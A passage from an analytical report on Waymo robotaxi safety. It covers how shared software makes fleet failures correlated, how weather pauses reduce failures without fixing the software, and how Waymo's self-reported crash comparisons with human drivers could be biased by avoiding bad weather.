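In its recall reports, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake on the same road, unlike human drivers. The 13 construction-zone events in the June recall happened on only three days, with five on one day and seven on another. They are therefore probably closer to three independent observations than to 13 for estimating how often the software fails.

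Shared weaknesses also change how a given failure rate affects a city. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 gets stuck on one day in 1,000. If the cars get stuck independently, about one is stuck each day, and ten or more are stuck on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they instead all get stuck when the power fails, and it fails on one day in 1,000, the average is still one stuck car a day, but all 1,000 block the streets on the same day.

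Remote operators can easily deal with the independent failures. If each car takes half an hour, as the passenger's car did in November, 20 operators can free 40 cars an hour, so they would need 25 hours to free 1,000. Anyone who relies on remote help in a safety argument therefore also has to state how many cars can need it at once.

Like Waymo's cars, those of the Chinese company Baidu have stopped together. At least a hundred of its robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in one city in the spring of 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The effect on traffic was similar, but if a technical fault caused the stops, they were not a case of functional insufficiency.

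Shared software also lets a company correct a fleet faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. Waymo applied its interim flood remedy to all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the San Antonio incident. But a faulty update can reach every vehicle just as quickly.

### Excluding bad weather

A company that stops driving in heavy rain excludes a condition its cars handle badly, which can reduce failures without any improvement in the software. Suppose a fleet meets flooded fast roads 100 times a year and drives into the water 10 times. If the company pauses service during flood warnings, and warnings precede 90% of the floods, the cars meet only 10 flooded roads a year and drive into the water once. But they still enter one flooded road in ten, so if the fleet grows tenfold, such failures return to 10 a year.

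The benefit depends on the weather limits taking effect in time. They did not keep cars off flooded streets in Atlanta in May or San Francisco in November, although Waymo had reduced its San Francisco fleet before the storm. Waymo acted earlier when more storms approached. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of the forecast and did not say when it would resume.

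The earlier a company pauses service, the more rides it loses. If a warning lasts 24 hours and water blocks a few roads for two of them, a company that suspends all service loses 22 hours when its cars could have driven, plus trips on dry roads during the other two. In November 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. If half of those were in the Bay Area, a one-day pause there would have canceled about 17,000 rides. In San Antonio, a much smaller market, passengers had no service for about five months.

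Some of those passengers will travel with human drivers instead, in the same rain. Whether that makes them safer depends on how Waymo's cars and human drivers compare in heavy rain, which a comparison over all weather doesn't show. During a pause, the cars also gain no experience in the excluded condition unless the company keeps testing in it. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 while it was still testing its cars in snow, so its winter service there will depend heavily on how well it enforces its limits.

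### Comparisons with human drivers

In November 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports a later claim, based on 170 million driverless miles, that Waymo is 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

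All these figures come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data gives some outside support. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, though this compares Waymo with its own past, not with human drivers.

A company can also look safer by avoiding difficult conditions. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles in good weather and three times per million in bad weather, and drive 5% of their miles in bad weather. Their average is 1.1 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that matches their crash rate in good weather and never drives in bad weather would appear 9% safer. Waymo says it uses statistically comparable human benchmarks, which should reduce this effect if they match road type and weather closely.

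Avoiding bad weather is unlikely to explain a 13-fold difference. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers in the conditions where both drive, more than 90% of the human drivers' pedestrian crashes would have to occur in conditions that Waymo avoids. Waymo's claimed advantage is therefore probably real for much of its driving, though its exact size is uncertain.

An average crash rate, like the pooled failure rate of a test fleet, doesn't show how much of the risk comes from driving in conditions the system wasn't designed for. The average can become a poor guide if the share of such driving grows, for example because the company expands to a wetter city or the limits meant to keep its cars out of bad weather fail more often.

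The average also covers many versions of the software. Waymo opened its freeway service only in 2025, so earlier miles on city streets provide little evidence about how its cars behave at a freeway closure.

Most of the failures in the table hardly affect crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the freeway incidents that led to the California ban, and the car that the flood carried away was empty. Regulators acted because a construction crew or a passenger could have been hurt. To estimate that risk, they need to know how often cars enter closed lanes and floodwater on each type of road and in each type of weather, and how often doing so endangers people.
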